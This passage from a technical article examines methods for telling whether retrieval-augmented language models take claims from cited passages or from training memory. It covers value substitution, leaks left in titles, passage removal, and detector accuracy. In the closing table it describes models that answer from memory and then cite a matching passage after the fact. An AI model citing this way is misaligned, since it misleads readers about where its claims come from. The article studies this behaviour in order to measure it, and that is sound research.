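They count these 140 as coming from the passages, because the answer reports the false value. The choice makes a large difference:

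| Treatment of the 140 objections | Qwen2.5-14B's rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as coming from the passages | 13.3% |
| Leave them out | 20.0% |
| Count them as coming from memory | 46.7% |

None of these treatments is quite right, because the model used both sources and told the reader that they disagreed, which is arguably the best thing it could do. Reporting objections as a third category would be clearer. Three people who labelled 120 of the 14B model's answers also struggled with objections. Their majority label differed from the program's on 20 answers. In 15 of those, the model followed the passage while objecting to it, and the majority attributed the answer to memory.

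A model can also detect a conflict without mentioning it in its answer. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five recent models documents that supported a wrong answer to questions the models could answer correctly. Only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned it much more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so a count based only on answers will miss some cases where a model detected the edit.

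### The year left in the title

In the first version of their experiment, Abbas and colleagues changed numbers in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might contain 2029 in every sentence. A model that answered "2016" could have taken the year from the title, but the program labelled such answers as coming from memory.

Human readers revealed the mistake when they disagreed with the program on 18 of 97 answers. The mistake caused 15 of those disagreements. The researchers then edited the titles as well and dropped items in which the number also appeared in the question.

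| Model and dataset | Rate before the correction | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |

The fault roughly doubled the rate on ASQA for two of the three models and had a larger effect on the other datasets. The corrected ELI5 and QAMPARI rates are less certain because they rest on only 4 and 3 claims from memory, respectively. Before the correction, all the rates were between 12% and 22%. The researchers took this agreement between datasets as a sign that the finding was stable, but experiments that share a fault can easily agree.

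Searching for the old number won't find every leak, since a passage can also give a date in words or imply it through someone's age. Testers can check for missed leaks by using invented facts. If a passage dates a made-up film to 1994 and the tester changes that to 1997, the model can't have learned the 1994 date in training. Any answer of "1994" must come from something the edit missed, so the measured memory rate on such items should be close to zero.

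Leaks also complicate tests that change something other than a number. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, replaced the name of a precedent in court opinions with "Doe v. Roe" and asked models to choose the correct legal holding. Depending on the model, the choice changed in 0% to 21.7% of cases. The models may have ignored the precedent, but they may also have been able to identify the holding from the surrounding text, which was unchanged.

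### Why removing a passage asks a different question

A tester could also delete a passage and see whether the answer survives. The best-known version of this comes from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*. It works in three steps:

1. Split the context into sentences, remove a random selection of them, and record how likely the model is to produce its original response.
2. Repeat this, typically 32 to 256 times, with a different selection each time.
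3. Fit a simple formula that predicts that likelihood from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its influence score.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected a claim from memory to be attributed to no part of the context. But a claim can also have low attribution scores when the model did read it in the passages. Suppose a model answers "1037" with 95% probability with the passages and 85% without them (invented numbers). Removing the passages lowers the probability by only 10 points, so the claim seems to come from memory. But if the tester changes the date in the passages to 1866 and the model answers "1866", the passages clearly determine its answer.

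If a model learned a fact in training, removing the passage that states it may not change the answer, even if the model was relying on that passage. Changing the fact in the passage is a better test of this, because it shows whether the answer follows the passage or the training data when they disagree. Removal can also miss a passage's influence when another passage repeats the same fact. If two passages give the same date, for example, deleting either one has little effect on the answer.

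Removal can also exaggerate influence. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) asked a model whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly said yes and cited the right two of ten documents. When the researchers removed each document in turn, they measured little influence for one cited document and a lot for seven uncited ones.

Their measure probably reflects rewording more than the influence of the removed documents. It compares the words and citations before and after each removal, and it averaged 0.97 on a scale where 1 means that nothing matched, so almost any deletion produced an almost entirely different text. This explanation seems more likely than their suggestion that documents about other American filmmakers may have supported the answer. Checking whether the answer was still "yes" would have been more informative.

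### Trying to detect memory without editing the passages

Value substitution is impractical in a live system because the system would have to answer every question a second time using false passages. Abbas and colleagues therefore tested whether measurements that take less computation could identify the claims they had labelled as coming from memory in their experiment.

They scored each method by its area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen claim from memory a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen claim from the passages, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1. The table gives averages over the six models.

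| What the method measures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's prediction of the disputed number | 0.79 |
| The same comparison over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| How much individual passages affect the claim's probability | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether an entailment model finds support in the passages | 0.51 |

ContextCite, tested only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.507 (interval 0.413 to 0.605). It did not help identify claims the model made from memory, but this doesn't mean that it fails at its own task of finding influential sentences.

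The entailment models did badly because, when a cited passage was on the right subject, they missed that its number differed from the claim's. Abbas and colleagues explain the result differently, arguing that support checks must fail because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. But their edit had removed the true number from every passage, so the citations did not agree. None of the 35 passages cited for Qwen2.5-7B's memory claims contained the number in the claim, compared with 96.5% of those cited for claims taken from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the number would have scored about 0.98.

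The argument holds for normal use, where the cited passage agrees with the claim whether the model read the date or remembered it, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate this.

The best method compares the model's prediction of the number with and without the passages. The passages barely change the prediction if the model already knows the number and change it a lot if it doesn't, so the comparison measures what the model knew rather than what it used. Knowledge is a useful clue to whether a claim came from memory, since 13% of the claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without passages did, compared with 3% of the others. But most of the known claims still followed the passages, and among them the method's score fell from 0.776 to 0.651.

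The method was also given the number to examine, which made the task easier. When it had to check every number in the answer and pick the most suspicious one, its score on the same model fell to 0.668. It also needs the probability of each token, which many closed models don't provide.

Even a detector with a fairly good score would raise many false alarms, because claims from memory are uncommon. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 20% of the rest. It would flag 64 claims correctly and 184 wrongly, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

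If a missed memory claim is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). If the two errors are equally bad, more than half of the flags must be correct, and no model's detector exceeded 45%. Missing a memory claim is arguably worse than asking a reader to check a good citation, so that threshold may be too strict. But when a miss counted three times as much as a false alarm, flagging substantially reduced the weighted total of errors only for Qwen2.5-14B, by 32%, and it brought no benefit for three of the six models.

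### How the results compare with planted phrases

Rates from value substitution are mostly lower than the 12% to 57% that Wallat and colleagues found with planted phrases, and overlap with the attributable rates of 2.9% to 14.8% that Khan and Bhuyan found for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Abbas and colleagues used that same model, and both groups tested it on QAMPARI:

| Test on QAMPARI | Result | 95% interval |
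|---|---|---|
| Citation moved to the passage with the planted phrase | 29 of 319 claims (9.1%) | 6.2% to 12.0% |
| Answer kept the old value after substitution | 3 of 124 claims (2.4%) | 0.8% to 6.9% |

(The second interval is calculated here from the counts, by the method Abbas and colleagues use for their other rates.)

Comparing the two results does not establish that 2.4% of the model's claims come from memory and the rest of the 9.1% from careless citing, because the groups used different prompts. Khan and Bhuyan told the model to use only the numbered passages. Value substitution also tests only claims that contain a suitable number. On QAMPARI, this limited the test to 174 of 800 answers and excluded most lists of names, the usual kind of answer on that dataset.

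Abbas and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than those of Wallat and colleagues. Two are convincing: the tests measure different things, and the 57% comes from a condition designed to provoke bad citations. The third, which they consider the most important, is that leaks like the one in their titles inflate such rates. This can't explain Wallat and colleagues' result, because a leftover date can only affect a test that tries to remove the date, and they removed nothing.

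The two tests could disagree even with the same prompt and the same claims, because one tests which passage the model cites and the other tests where its answer came from. No published experiment appears to run both tests on the same claims. The table shows what each combination of results would suggest.

| After planting the phrase | After changing the value | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The citation moves | The model gives the false value | It reads the answer in the passages but cites by matching words |
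| The citation moves | The model keeps the old value | It answers from memory and attaches a matching passage, which is post-rationalization |
| The citation stays | The model gives the false value | It probably used the passages and cites carefully |
| The citation stays | The model keeps the old value | It answers from memory and finds real support, or it used the passage at first and rejected the edit |

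The bottom row is the hardest to interpret. A small change to the date makes it less likely that the model rejected the edit for being absurd, and its answer may include an objection that shows whether it did. The other rows also give only tentative evidence when they rest on one claim, since a single citation can move for reasons unrelated to the phrase.

To fill in the table, the tester should start both tests from the same clean run and keep the edits in separate contexts. The planted phrase can be the number itself, so that both tests concern the same part of the same claim. For the Seljuk claim, one run would add "1037" to an unrelated passage and leave the genuine source unchanged, and the other would change 1037 to 1040 in every passage.

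Even the third row doesn't show that the model cited the passage it used, since every passage that gave the date now gives the same false one. A tester could instead put 1034 in passage 1 and 1040 in passage 2. A model that answers "1034" and cites passage 2 has cited the wrong source, and an ordinary support check would catch the error. But the passages would then conflict, which may make the model read them more carefully than it normally would.
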